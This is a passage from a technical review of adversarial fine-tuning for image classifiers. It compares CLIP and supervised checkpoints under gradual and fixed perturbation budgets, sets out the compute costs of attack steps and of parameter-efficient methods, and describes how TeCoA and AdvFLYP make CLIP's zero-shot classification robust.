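|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 37.3 / 16.9 / 26.5 | 71.0 / 22.7 / 46.4 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 12.7 / 5.7 / 8.9 | 73.8 / 39.1 / 57.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | 61.1 / 37.6 / 49.9 | 84.1 / 45.7 / 66.6 |
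| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 24.1 / 14.4 / 18.9 | 80.7 / 49.1 / 65.9 |
| Swin-B, supervised | 56.4 / 32.1 / 44.4 | 79.8 / 39.5 / 60.9 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 37.3 / 17.0 / 26.6 | 67.8 / 20.1 / 42.6 |

With ε fixed, the CLIP ViT-B's robust accuracy was 11.2 points lower than the supervised version's, and the CLIP ConvNeXt-B's was 23.2 points lower. Raising ε gradually improved all six checkpoints, but the two CLIP models gained 33 to 35 points of robust accuracy, while the supervised ones gained only 3 to 8.

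Raising ε gradually gave higher clean accuracy than a fixed ε in all 30 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. The fixed ε gave higher robust accuracy in nine of them, all with supervised checkpoints on Caltech256, CUB or Dogs. Both CLIP checkpoints were more robust with the gradual increase on every dataset.

The results by dataset show how consistent CLIP's lead was. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, after the perturbation was raised gradually to 4/255.

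| Dataset | ViT-B, supervised | ViT-B, CLIP | ConvNeXt-B, supervised | ConvNeXt-B, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 58.6 / 13.2 | 69.8 / 33.9 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 81.7 / 50.7 |
| Caltech256 | 78.7 / 41.7 | 74.8 / 46.6 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 81.2 / 52.7 |
| Cars | 73.4 / 19.1 | 86.7 / 58.6 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 / 23.6 | 74.4 / 35.7 | 85.2 / 45.0 | 79.1 / 42.1 |
| Dogs | 70.7 / 15.7 | 63.2 / 20.9 | 78.4 / 26.3 | 70.9 / 25.9 |

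For ViT-B, CLIP gave higher robust accuracy than supervised weights on all five datasets, and led by 39.5 points on Cars. The supervised ViT-B had higher clean accuracy on Caltech256 and Dogs.

For ConvNeXt-B, CLIP weights were more robust than supervised weights only on Aircraft and Cars. On Caltech256, CLIP trailed by more than eight points in both clean and robust accuracy. On CUB and Dogs, its clean accuracy was six to eight points lower and its robust accuracy slightly lower. CLIP's mean lead in robust accuracy was 3.4 points, but the differences ranged from −8.8 to +16.4 points, too wide a spread across five datasets to establish that lead. The supervised ConvNeXt-B was 0.7 points ahead on expected robustness.

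#### Why the lead varies by dataset

Pretraining data could explain much of this pattern. CLIP's captions may have given it an advantage on cars and aircraft, while ImageNet covers everyday objects, birds and dogs much better. The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the supervised checkpoints may have trained on some of the test images.

Training data may also account for the larger gap with ViT-B. The supervised ViT-B was trained with only ImageNet-1K labels, while the supervised ConvNeXt-B was also trained with ImageNet-22K labels. The experiments do not separate the effect of data from that of architecture.

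CLIP's lead with ConvNeXt-B also depends on which supervised checkpoint it is compared with. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained only on ImageNet-22K averaged 9.2 points more under TRADES, and 2.9 more under classic training, than the version with an extra ImageNet-1K stage. Ngnawé and colleagues used the version with the extra stage, so a stronger supervised baseline could erase CLIP's 3.4-point lead.

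#### Results at 8/255

The ranking was the same at the larger perturbation size. After the perturbation was raised gradually to 8/255, the CLIP ViT-B averaged 68.6% clean and 24.9% robust accuracy, compared with 63.9% and 11.6% for the supervised version. The CLIP ConvNeXt-B averaged 76.4% and 32.2%, compared with 79.0% and 28.1% for its supervised version.

With ε fixed at 8/255, none of these four models exceeded 20% clean accuracy on average. Supervised weights still outperformed CLIP for both architectures, but all four results were too poor to be useful.

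#### Attack strength and repeated runs

Most of these robust accuracies come from APGD alone, which can miss perturbations that AutoAttack would find. Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on Swin-B, for Cars and Aircraft. After gradual training, robust accuracy was 0.6 to 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD. If the other models behave similarly, CLIP would still lead with ViT-B. For ConvNeXt-B, a difference of a few points on one dataset is less certain, because neither checkpoint was tested with AutoAttack.

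Repeated runs may also give different results. For Swin-B on Cars with ε fixed at 8/255, one table lists 13.2% clean accuracy and another lists 6.5%, possibly because the figures come from separate runs. The corresponding figures for gradual training agree.

### Earlier evidence for robust pretraining

The results weaken an earlier argument against CLIP checkpoints. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pretraining on more images could replace robust pretraining. A CLIP checkpoint adversarially fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, with ε fixed at 8/255, was no more robust than a standard ImageNet-1K checkpoint. Robust ImageNet-1K checkpoints did far better, and the paper concluded that robust pretraining was necessary.

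The earlier experiments used a fixed ε and a large perturbation, the conditions that were worst for CLIP in the later study. Caltech256 is also one of the datasets on which CLIP helped least when the perturbation was raised gradually. The finding therefore holds for that recipe, but it does not show that CLIP features are useless for robust models.

Comparing the CLIP models with robust checkpoints gives a more balanced picture. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned robust models from the ARES-Bench team on three of the datasets. The next table compares the robust accuracy of these models, trained with ε fixed at 4/255, with that of the CLIP models, trained with ε raised gradually to 4/255.

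| Dataset | ViT-B, robust | ViT-B, CLIP | ConvNeXt-B, robust | ConvNeXt-B, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 43.3 | 33.9 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Caltech256 | 57.7 | 46.6 | 67.1 | 52.7 |
| Cars | 49.3 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 74.1 |

CLIP beat the robust weights on Cars for both architectures, although its pretraining included no attacks. The robust weights led by 9 to 14 points on the other two datasets, so they still look like the safer choice when available.

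Robust checkpoints also have less need for a gradual increase in perturbation. Using one increased the robust ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy on Aircraft from 78.3% to 80.2% but lowered its robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%. Such a model probably loses some of its initial robustness during a long period with weak or no attacks.

### Conflicting gradients

Ngnawé and colleagues propose that the clean and adversarial losses pull the weights in different directions near a standard checkpoint. Let L_c be the loss on clean images and L_a the loss on attacked ones. A small step of size η that lowers L_a changes the clean loss by approximately

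$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_a = -\eta\,\|\nabla L_c\|\,\|\nabla L_a\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, training on attacked images also teaches the model to classify clean ones. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect on the clean loss, and if it is negative, the clean loss rises. A fixed ε could then keep the model from learning the task, while a run that starts at zero learns the task before the conflict begins.

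The idea comes from Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023). In *AutoLoRa*, they fine-tuned ResNets with a TRADES-type loss and measured the cosine between the gradients of its clean term and its penalty for changed predictions. The average cosine was low, which they took as a cause of unstable training. To address this, they updated the backbone on attacked images only and trained a small added branch on the clean ones.

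However, their ResNets had robust pretraining, so the measurement is weak evidence about standard checkpoints, and they did not test CLIP. The TRADES penalty also differs from the loss in classic adversarial training, which is only cross-entropy on attacked images.

The evidence for standard checkpoints is indirect. Ngnawé and colleagues plotted the losses of Swin-B on Cars and found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss. With ε fixed, neither loss fell much in the first 20 epochs, and the two stayed nearly equal. This would happen if the model gave almost the same prediction for every image, which can also occur in adversarial training from random weights at large ε. When ε was raised gradually, the clean loss fell first and stayed low while the adversarial loss came down.

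These curves are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The study does not report the angle between the gradients, and its loss curves are for a supervised checkpoint, so they can't explain why a fixed ε hurts CLIP more than supervised weights. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether delayed learning is the only cause of suboptimal transfer, and which properties of pretraining make robust fine-tuning work.

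### The same CLIP checkpoint in two studies

The CLIP ConvNeXt-B that did so badly at a fixed ε was among the best models in the forty-model benchmark, which also fixed ε at 4/255. It ranked high there when trained with TRADES, whose loss term on clean images may have had a similar effect to the early epochs of a gradual schedule.

But the clean term can't be the whole explanation. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the same checkpoint still averaged 51.4% with classic training, which has no clean term. The supervised ConvNeXt-B that Ngnawé and colleagues used averaged 50.4% there, so CLIP had no disadvantage.

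The benchmark average covers other datasets and test conditions, and it could hide a failure on some of them. Only Cars and Aircraft appear in both studies, and CLIP's clean accuracy was about 3% on each in the fixed-ε runs of Ngnawé and colleagues. If the benchmark model had done equally badly on both, it would have needed to average about 76% on the other four datasets to reach 51.4% overall. That is possible, because two of the four are fairly easy, but it would be unusually high for classic training.

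Tuning may also explain why the two studies' results differ. The benchmark's hyperparameter search took 140 minutes per configuration and the later study's took 30, but the hardware differed, so the two budgets are hard to compare. The benchmark also used a separate learning rate for the head, which lets a new head learn quickly while the pretrained features change slowly.

A short search could easily miss a suitable learning rate for CLIP. Ngnawé and colleagues searched between 0.00001 and 0.1, while Goldblum and colleagues found that CLIP's best rate in ordinary fine-tuning was 0.0001, near the low end of that range. Clean accuracy is also little help in choosing between settings when nearly all of them leave the model close to chance. Neither study tested the effect of the clean term or of tuning separately.

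The two studies agree more closely on ViT-B. With classic training at a fixed ε, the CLIP version averaged 9 points less than the supervised one in the benchmark, and it also trailed in the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues. With TRADES, CLIP led by 1 point in the benchmark, much less than its lead when ε was raised gradually.

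## Compute: short runs, frozen backbones and the cost of pretraining

Most of the accuracies so far come from runs of 40 to 300 epochs, which not everyone has the compute for. After only five epochs on small datasets, a ViT-B with CLIP or supervised ImageNet-1K weights had risen above chance, while the MAE and DINO versions were still near it. Freezing the backbone saves little time, because computing the attacks takes most of it, and with a standard checkpoint it also loses most or all of the robustness. When compute is limited, a robust checkpoint is often the better choice, though not for every architecture.

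### The cost of the attack steps

With K attack steps per weight update, a batch takes K + 1 times as much compute as in ordinary training, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Over E epochs, each training image goes through E(K + 1) forward and backward passes.

| Epochs | No attack | K = 2 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 550 |
| 300 | 300 | 900 | 3,300 |

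Five epochs with a ten-step attack thus take slightly more passes than 50 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

This count somewhat overstates the cost, because an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts a forward pass as one unit, a full backward pass as two, and the attack's backward pass as one. An ordinary update then costs 3 units and an update of classic adversarial training costs 2K + 3, which gives a ratio of

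$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

The ratio is 2.3 for two steps and 7.7 for ten. TRADES also processes the clean image, and with ten steps it needs about nine times as much compute as ordinary training, according to the paper.

Measured times are consistent with the second count. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin on Caltech256 for 40 epochs on one A100 GPU, with and without seven-step PGD.

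| Trained part | Without attacks | With attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.26 hours | 13.50 hours | 6.0 |
| Head only | 0.71 hours | 11.98 hours | 16.9 |

When the whole network is trained, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.7, while the simpler K + 1 rule predicts 8. Training only the head makes ordinary fine-tuning about three times faster but adversarial fine-tuning only 11% faster, because every attack step still needs a forward pass through the whole backbone and a backward pass to the pixels.

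Raising ε gradually can save some compute. Ngnawé and colleagues keep ε at zero for the first 12 of 50 epochs. If the code skips the attack during those epochs, a seven-step run takes 316 passes per image instead of 400.

### Five-epoch runs

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* repeated its full fine-tuning with five epochs instead of 50. The maximum sum score is 30, and a model that gave every image the same answer would score about 0.55 if all classes were equally common. The table gives the scores for ViT-B with TRADES.

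| Pretraining | 5 epochs | 50 epochs | Share reached after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.90 | 12.83 | 38% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1K | 4.17 | 12.50 | 33% |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-1K labels | 2.40 | 15.24 | 16% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22K | 0.90 | 9.20 | 10% |
| MAE | 0.67 | 10.92 | 6% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22K then 1K | 0.53 | 7.77 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.35 | 5.33 | 7% |

MAE depends most on a long run. It had learned almost nothing after five epochs but came within 1.6 points of the supervised ImageNet-1K model after 50. DINO also started near chance, but it was still far behind after 50 epochs. The CLIP checkpoint with further supervised training ranked third of the seven after five epochs and first after 50.

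CLIP's early lead depends on the loss. With classic adversarial training, plain CLIP scored 0.74 after five epochs, behind supervised ImageNet-1K (2.72), MAE (1.53) and DINO (1.07). Ngnawé and colleagues found that models trained this way at a fixed ε often take ten or more epochs to start learning the task, so many five-epoch runs probably end too early.

Across all architectures, the highest five-epoch score was 7.73, from a robust ConvNeXt-T with classic training. The best standard checkpoint was a supervised Swin-B, which scored 7.27 with TRADES. Their mean accuracies differ by only 1.5 percentage points. ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-22K weights, the best model overall after 50 epochs, scored 5.78 after five epochs, compared with 6.42 for its ImageNet-1K version.

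The best 50-epoch score, 19.79, is about 2.6 times the best five-epoch score. The paper's figure of "61% higher" is how far the five-epoch score falls below the 50-epoch score.

Because the benchmark used large batches, five epochs gave only five weight updates on Flowers and about 35 on Stanford Cars, compared with more than 6,000 on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an MAE ViT-S on ordinary ImageNet images and reached 69.5% clean accuracy after five epochs, compared with 77.5% after a much longer run. MAE can therefore adapt in a few epochs when the dataset is large, at least without attacks. Smaller batches would give more updates per epoch and might help MAE on small datasets too, but the benchmark used only one batch size.

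### Training only the head

The benchmark also tested frozen backbones, training only the linear head for 50 epochs. A robust DeiT-S scored highest at 9.13, and the best standard checkpoint, EVA-02-B, scored 8.11. Among the standard ViT-B checkpoints with TRADES, the two CLIP versions scored 6.94 and 6.61, supervised ImageNet-1K 4.34, MAE 0.87 and DINO 0.56. MAE's low score fits the earlier finding that its features need tuning before they separate classes well.

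*A Guide to Robust Generalization* recommends these frozen runs as a low-compute way to predict which checkpoints will do well in full fine-tuning. They predict the 50-epoch results better than the five-epoch runs do, particularly with TRADES, but they save little compute. By the unit count above, a ten-step attack with a frozen backbone takes 21 units per update instead of 23, a saving of about 9%, whereas a five-epoch run saves 90%.

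A frozen model can also have a high sum score without being robust. Twelve of the 30 accuracies are for clean or corrupted images, so a model with no accuracy under the three attacks could still score 8. The benchmark's Borda ranking suggests that this happened often. With TRADES, a frozen EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, had a sum score of 0.54, about what a model that always predicts the same class would get, yet it ranked tenth of 80. Such a model stays correct on that one class under any attack, which is enough to beat models whose robust accuracy falls to zero.

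### Methods that train few parameters

Hua and colleagues measured the effect on robustness directly in December 2023. They compared full fine-tuning and head-only training with four methods in between:

- adapters, which are small layers added to each block
- LoRA, which adds a low-rank update to some attention weights
- training only the biases
- training extra input tokens called prompts

All runs used seven-step PGD at a fixed ε of 8/255 and a search over learning rate and weight decay. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD for ViT-B. The supervised and robust checkpoints were both pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

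| Trained part | CIFAR-10, supervised | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, supervised | Caltech256, CLIP | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 87.9 / 50.5 | 78.5 / 45.3 | 89.3 / 51.6 | 52.8 / 25.9 | 37.2 / 5.3 | 71.0 / 36.7 |
| Adapters | 64.2 / 29.1 | 58.7 / 28.5 | 88.2 / 52.6 | 46.2 / 10.9 | 8.0 / 6.6 | 78.1 / 46.5 |
| LoRA | 82.4 / 47.7 | 69.4 / 41.0 | 90.0 / 56.3 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 4.9 / 4.9 | 75.2 / 45.2 |
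| Biases | 56.3 / 31.2 | 55.9 / 32.1 | 88.3 / 52.9 | 41.1 / 16.1 | 8.6 / 5.0 | 77.1 / 47.2 |
| Prompts | 68.6 / 31.4 | 40.4 / 24.9 | 88.6 / 54.3 | 36.9 / 9.9 | 7.7 / 4.9 | 75.5 / 46.8 |
| Head only | 53.0 / 0.2 | 74.9 / 0.0 | 84.4 / 35.8 | 53.8 / 0.5 | 26.1 / 0.5 | 79.4 / 48.2 |

With the supervised checkpoint, full fine-tuning gave the highest robust accuracy on both datasets. LoRA came within three points of it on CIFAR-10 but learned nothing on Caltech256. The CLIP checkpoint was no better for these methods. A head trained on CLIP's frozen features reached 74.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 53.0% for the supervised features, but it had no robustness.

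The CLIP results on Caltech256 are too poor to be useful for comparing the methods. Even full fine-tuning reached only 5.3% robust accuracy, and the LoRA model had the same accuracy with and without attacks, which suggests it predicted the same class for every image.

Raising ε gradually might have improved these runs, but it could not rescue a linear head on a frozen standard backbone. Let g be the backbone and h any head trained on its features. Suppose x and x′ are images from different classes and the attacker can find a permitted δ such that

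$$g(x+\delta)=g(x')$$

The head receives identical input for x + δ and x′, so it predicts the same class for both, and at least one prediction is wrong. Adversarial training of h cannot change this, because the overlap arises in g. The attacker can also adjust far more values than it has to match, since a ViT-B turns 150,528 pixel values into 768 features. In practice, the attacker doesn't need an exact match and only has to push the features across the head's decision boundary. Full fine-tuning can change g so that small pixel changes move the features less.

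Adapters, LoRA, biases and prompts change the features, but only in restricted ways. Which weights are trained may matter as much as how many. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, run one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then train only the top 5% of the weights they searched. On CIFAR-10, with a ViT-B starting from standard ImageNet-1K weights, their method beat LoRA by 2.8 points under 20-step PGD with fewer trainable parameters. It also beat full adversarial fine-tuning under all four attacks they used. The method saves memory but not compute, because the backward pass still calculates every gradient.

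### The cost of MAE pretraining

Public checkpoints are free to download, so pretraining compute matters mainly to someone who needs a new checkpoint, for example for medical or satellite images. MAE pretrains for 800 epochs, but each is short because the encoder skips the hidden patches. Xu and colleagues list these times for ImageNet on four A6000 GPUs, estimated from the length of one epoch.

| Training | Epochs | ViT-S, hours | ViT-B, hours |
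|---|---|---|---|
| MAE pretraining | 800 | 60 | 109 |
| One-step adversarial training | 300 | 46 | 113 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 300 | 188 | 451 |

For ViT-B, an epoch of MAE pretraining takes about eight minutes, and an epoch of ten-step adversarial training takes about 90 minutes. The 800 epochs of MAE pretraining therefore take as long as 73 epochs of adversarial training.

The MAE times may even be too high. MIMIR attacks the images during pretraining, yet it took only 2% longer than MAE for ViT-S and 4% longer for ViT-B. An attack step should add far more than that, and Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mutual-information penalty alone. The MAE times may therefore include the attack, or data loading may have limited the speed of both methods.

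Whether MAE pretraining saves time overall depends on the attack used afterwards. For ViT-S, 800 epochs of MAE followed by 100 epochs of one-step adversarial training would take about 75 hours, compared with 46 hours for 300 adversarial epochs from random weights. With a ten-step attack, pretraining and fine-tuning would take about 122 hours, compared with 188 hours from random weights. Pretraining also saves time with the one-step attack if the checkpoint is reused for a second model.

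Masked pretraining saves less compute with convolutional networks, which cannot simply drop the hidden patches. Xu and colleagues used sparse convolution to pretrain a ConvNeXt this way and note that it is less efficient. Supervised pretraining may also take less compute than MAE. By the unit count, 300 ordinary epochs should take three fifths as long as 300 one-step adversarial epochs, or roughly 28 hours for ViT-S and 68 for ViT-B.

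### Robust checkpoints on a small budget

A robust checkpoint can make adversarial fine-tuning unnecessary when the new task resembles the one it was trained on. Hua and colleagues froze a robust Swin-B and trained a new head on ordinary Caltech256 images. The model reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 47.1% under PGD at ε = 8/255. Full adversarial fine-tuning of a standard Swin-B reached only 62.7% and 34.8%. For the same architecture, dataset and number of epochs, Zhao and Bagchi report that training only the head takes 0.71 hours, while full adversarial fine-tuning takes 13.5 hours.

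This shortcut failed on CIFAR-10, where the frozen robust Swin-B reached only 21.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 51.8% for the standard Swin-B after full adversarial fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues compared head-only training with full fine-tuning across 51 models and five datasets, both with and without attacks. The relative gain in clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the relative gain in robust accuracy. Two runs without attacks, one head-only and one with full fine-tuning, can therefore show whether freezing is likely to be worthwhile before any adversarial training is run.

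Fine-tuning a standard checkpoint without adversarial attacks does not make it robust. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked a ViT-B with ImageNet-21K weights during ordinary fine-tuning on Caltech256. At ε = 1/255, robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after 400 updates and fell to about 10% by the end of training.

If the task needs adversarial fine-tuning, starting from a robust checkpoint also makes it safer to train with weaker attacks. Zhao and Bagchi replaced seven-step PGD with a one-step attack on a robust Swin-B. Training took about a quarter of the time, and robust accuracy fell on average by 0.4 points at ε = 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting appeared only at larger ε. By contrast, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights with the same attack at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness. Zhao and Bagchi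 did not test standard checkpoints.

Before full fine-tuning of a robust model, training the head alone can also help and takes little compute. Hua and colleagues trained the head of a robust Swin-B on ordinary Caltech256 images, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network. This gave 52.9% robust accuracy, compared with 49.1% when starting from a random head. Training the head on attacked images instead gave 55.4%, but that stage takes almost as much compute as full adversarial fine-tuning.

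The benchmark results are less favourable to robust checkpoints. The next table compares these checkpoints with standard supervised ImageNet-1K checkpoints of the same architecture, using the better of the two losses in each case.

| Architecture | Standard, 5 epochs | Robust, 5 epochs | Standard, head only | Robust, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.26 | 6.60 | 3.47 | 6.19 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5.52 | 7.73 | 4.37 | 7.57 |
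| DeiT-S | 5.39 | 3.80 | 2.97 | 9.13 |
| ViT-B | 4.17 | 2.86 | 4.34 | 1.74 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.42 | 3.35 | 5.60 | 3.39 |

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls robust pretraining the clear winner when resources are limited, because robust checkpoints took the top three places by Borda score in both protocols. Those places all went to the three smaller architectures. The two larger ones scored lower with robust weights than with standard weights, even when only the head was trained.

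The robust ViT-B's head-only score of 1.74, a mean accuracy of about 6%, is more likely due to poor tuning than to poor features. The benchmark's fixed search time allowed fewer trials for large models. With a different robust ViT-B and a frozen backbone, Hua and colleagues reached 79.4% clean and 48.2% robust accuracy on Caltech256.

Public robust checkpoints exist for only a few architectures, and the benchmark found none with 5 to 10 million parameters. Someone who has to make one can estimate when it repays its cost. If robust pretraining costs P, and each later run costs c_s from a standard checkpoint and c_r from the robust one, the break-even number of runs is

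$$n = \frac{P}{c_s - c_r}$$

Suppose P covers 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training on ImageNet, starting from public supervised weights. That is 150 passes over 1.28 million images, or 192 million image passes. On Stanford Cars, 50 epochs with a ten-step attack take 3.8 million image passes, and five epochs take 0.38 million. If the robust checkpoint allows five epochs instead of 50, the passes saved add up to P after 56 runs on Stanford Cars, or after eight on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

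A search for good settings on several datasets can easily use 56 runs, but the calculation holds only if five epochs are enough. In the benchmark, the robust ConvNeXt-T's best score rose from 7.73 to 14.71 when it trained for 50 epochs.

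## What adversarial fine-tuning leaves of CLIP's zero-shot ability

The fine-tuning experiments so far replaced CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which sorts images into categories named in text, with a new classification head. Adversarial fine-tuning can also make the zero-shot classifier robust, but it lowers clean accuracy. TeCoA, the first standard method, raised robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 0.3% to 38.2% on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning, but lowered clean accuracy from 64.1% to 50.3%. A newer method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on captioned web images with CLIP's own pretraining loss. It loses less clean accuracy and gains more robustness, and its ablations suggest that the captions matter more than the loss.

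### Zero-shot classification under attack

Let f be the image encoder with weights θ, g the text encoder, and t_k a short text that names class k, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP picks the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

$$s_k(x)=\frac{f_\theta(x)^\top g(t_k)}{\|f_\theta(x)\|\,\|g(t_k)\|},\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max_k s_k(x)$$

An attack needs a loss to raise. Dividing the similarities by a temperature τ and applying a softmax turns them into class probabilities, and PGD then searches for the perturbation that makes the true class y least likely:

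$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)/\tau}}$$

The text vectors do not depend on the image, so the attacker computes them once and backpropagates only through the image encoder.

Suppose there are two classes and τ is 0.01. An image has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat", which gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If an attack shifts the similarities to 0.26 and 0.27, that probability drops to 27% and the prediction changes to "cat".

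Such shifts are easy to cause in the original model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (*Robust CLIP*, 2024) measured the 0.3% robust accuracy above for a CLIP ViT-B/32, a ViT-B with 32-by-32-pixel patches.

### TeCoA

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). TeCoA uses labelled ImageNet images and texts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes to train the image encoder to minimise the same loss that the attack maximises. The text encoder stays frozen, so its class vectors work as a fixed classification head. After training, the user can replace these texts with texts for any other set of classes.

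The method improved CLIP's robust accuracy by more than 31 points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small addition to the input instead of the encoder's weights. Fine-tuning the encoder worked better than prompt tuning when the loss used text, but worse when it did not.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports that TeCoA was originally trained for ten epochs with two-step PGD at ε = 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it at the same ε for two epochs, with ten attack steps and a different optimiser. The table compares both versions with the original ViT-B/32, giving clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at ε = 1/255.

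| Model | ImageNet | 13 unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2 / 0.0 | 64.1 / 0.3 |
| TeCoA, original recipe | 54.6 / 35.8 | 50.3 / 38.2 |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3 / 53.2 | 53.1 / 38.2 |

The better recipe added 15.7 points of clean and 17.4 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet, but only 2.8 points of clean accuracy and no robust accuracy on the unseen datasets. The retrained model classified clean ImageNet images better than the original CLIP did, but was 11 points worse on the unseen datasets. A good result on the fine-tuning dataset is therefore weak evidence of how much zero-shot ability is left.

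The loss also varies greatly between datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues used TeCoA at ε = 2/255 to train a larger CLIP model, a ViT-L with 14-pixel patches.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| Caltech101 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 70.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 93.2 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| Flowers-102 | 79.2 | 51.8 | 27.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 | 22.2 |
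| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 12.8 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.8 | 14.0 | 5.8 |

After adversarial fine-tuning, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on clean images fell by about three points for everyday objects and by 27 to 37 points for flowers, cars and satellite images. ImageNet has many classes of everyday objects but few for specific car models or flower species.

CLIP loses more of its zero-shot ability when it is fine-tuned on larger perturbations. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, used TeCoA to fine-tune ViT-B/32 models at four values of ε and tested each model at the ε it was trained on. They averaged the results over ImageNet and 15 unseen datasets, on which the original CLIP had an average clean accuracy of 65.6%.

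| ε in training and testing | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3 | 38.4 |
| 2/255 | 49.2 | 26.3 |
| 3/255 | 42.9 | 18.9 |
| 4/255 | 37.5 | 14.0 |

At 4/255, the usual value for ImageNet models, this CLIP loses 28 points of clean accuracy and resists only one attack in seven. Model size helps. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a ViT-L at 4/255, and on their 13 datasets its clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.2%, while its robust accuracy was 31.9%.

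### Why unseen classes lose accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the damage to TeCoA's fixed set of texts. The loss depends only on how an image compares with the texts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so fine-tuning can distort how the image compares with any other text.

A short calculation from Cui and colleagues makes this more precise. Let u_a and u_b be the text vectors of two classes, scaled to length one, and let Δr be the change that fine-tuning and the attack together cause in the image's scaled feature vector. The gap between the two similarities then changes by

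$$\Delta(s_a-s_b)=(u_a-u_b)^\top\Delta r$$

Only the part of Δr along u_a − u_b affects the choice between classes a and b. If a and b are two models of sports car, a shift in that direction can reverse the prediction on Stanford Cars. The same shift barely changes TeCoA's loss, because both cars still match the ImageNet class "sports car" and no pair of ImageNet classes differs mainly in that direction. The loss may even encourage such shifts, since it pulls all images of a class towards a single text embedding.

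Fine-tuning on attacked images also moves CLIP's weights further from their original values than fine-tuning on clean images does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, using TinyImageNet, a small 200-class version of ImageNet. The distance grew throughout training.

The loss of clean accuracy seems to depend at least as much on the direction in which fine-tuning moves the features as on how far it moves them. Cui and colleagues measured this distance on clean images for several methods. TeCoA's features had a squared distance of 0.44 from the original ones, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.78. AGFT, which trains on the original model's softened predictions instead of hard labels, moved the features further, to 0.60, but its average clean accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 49.2% for TeCoA.

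### AdvFLYP

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the ImageNet labels and the classification loss. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's pretraining with attacked images. CLIP's original training pairs are not public, so the researchers sampled one million image-text pairs from the web collection LAION-400M, slightly fewer images than ImageNet-1K has.

Each training step takes a batch of N = 256 pairs. The attack perturbs all the images together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss on the whole batch:

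$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\ldots,\|\delta_N\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\;t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

Training uses two-step PGD at ε = 1/255 and updates only the image encoder. A second version adds two penalties, one on changes in the image's features and one on changes in its similarities to the texts. Both penalties compare the attacked image's output with the clean image's output and with the original CLIP's output.

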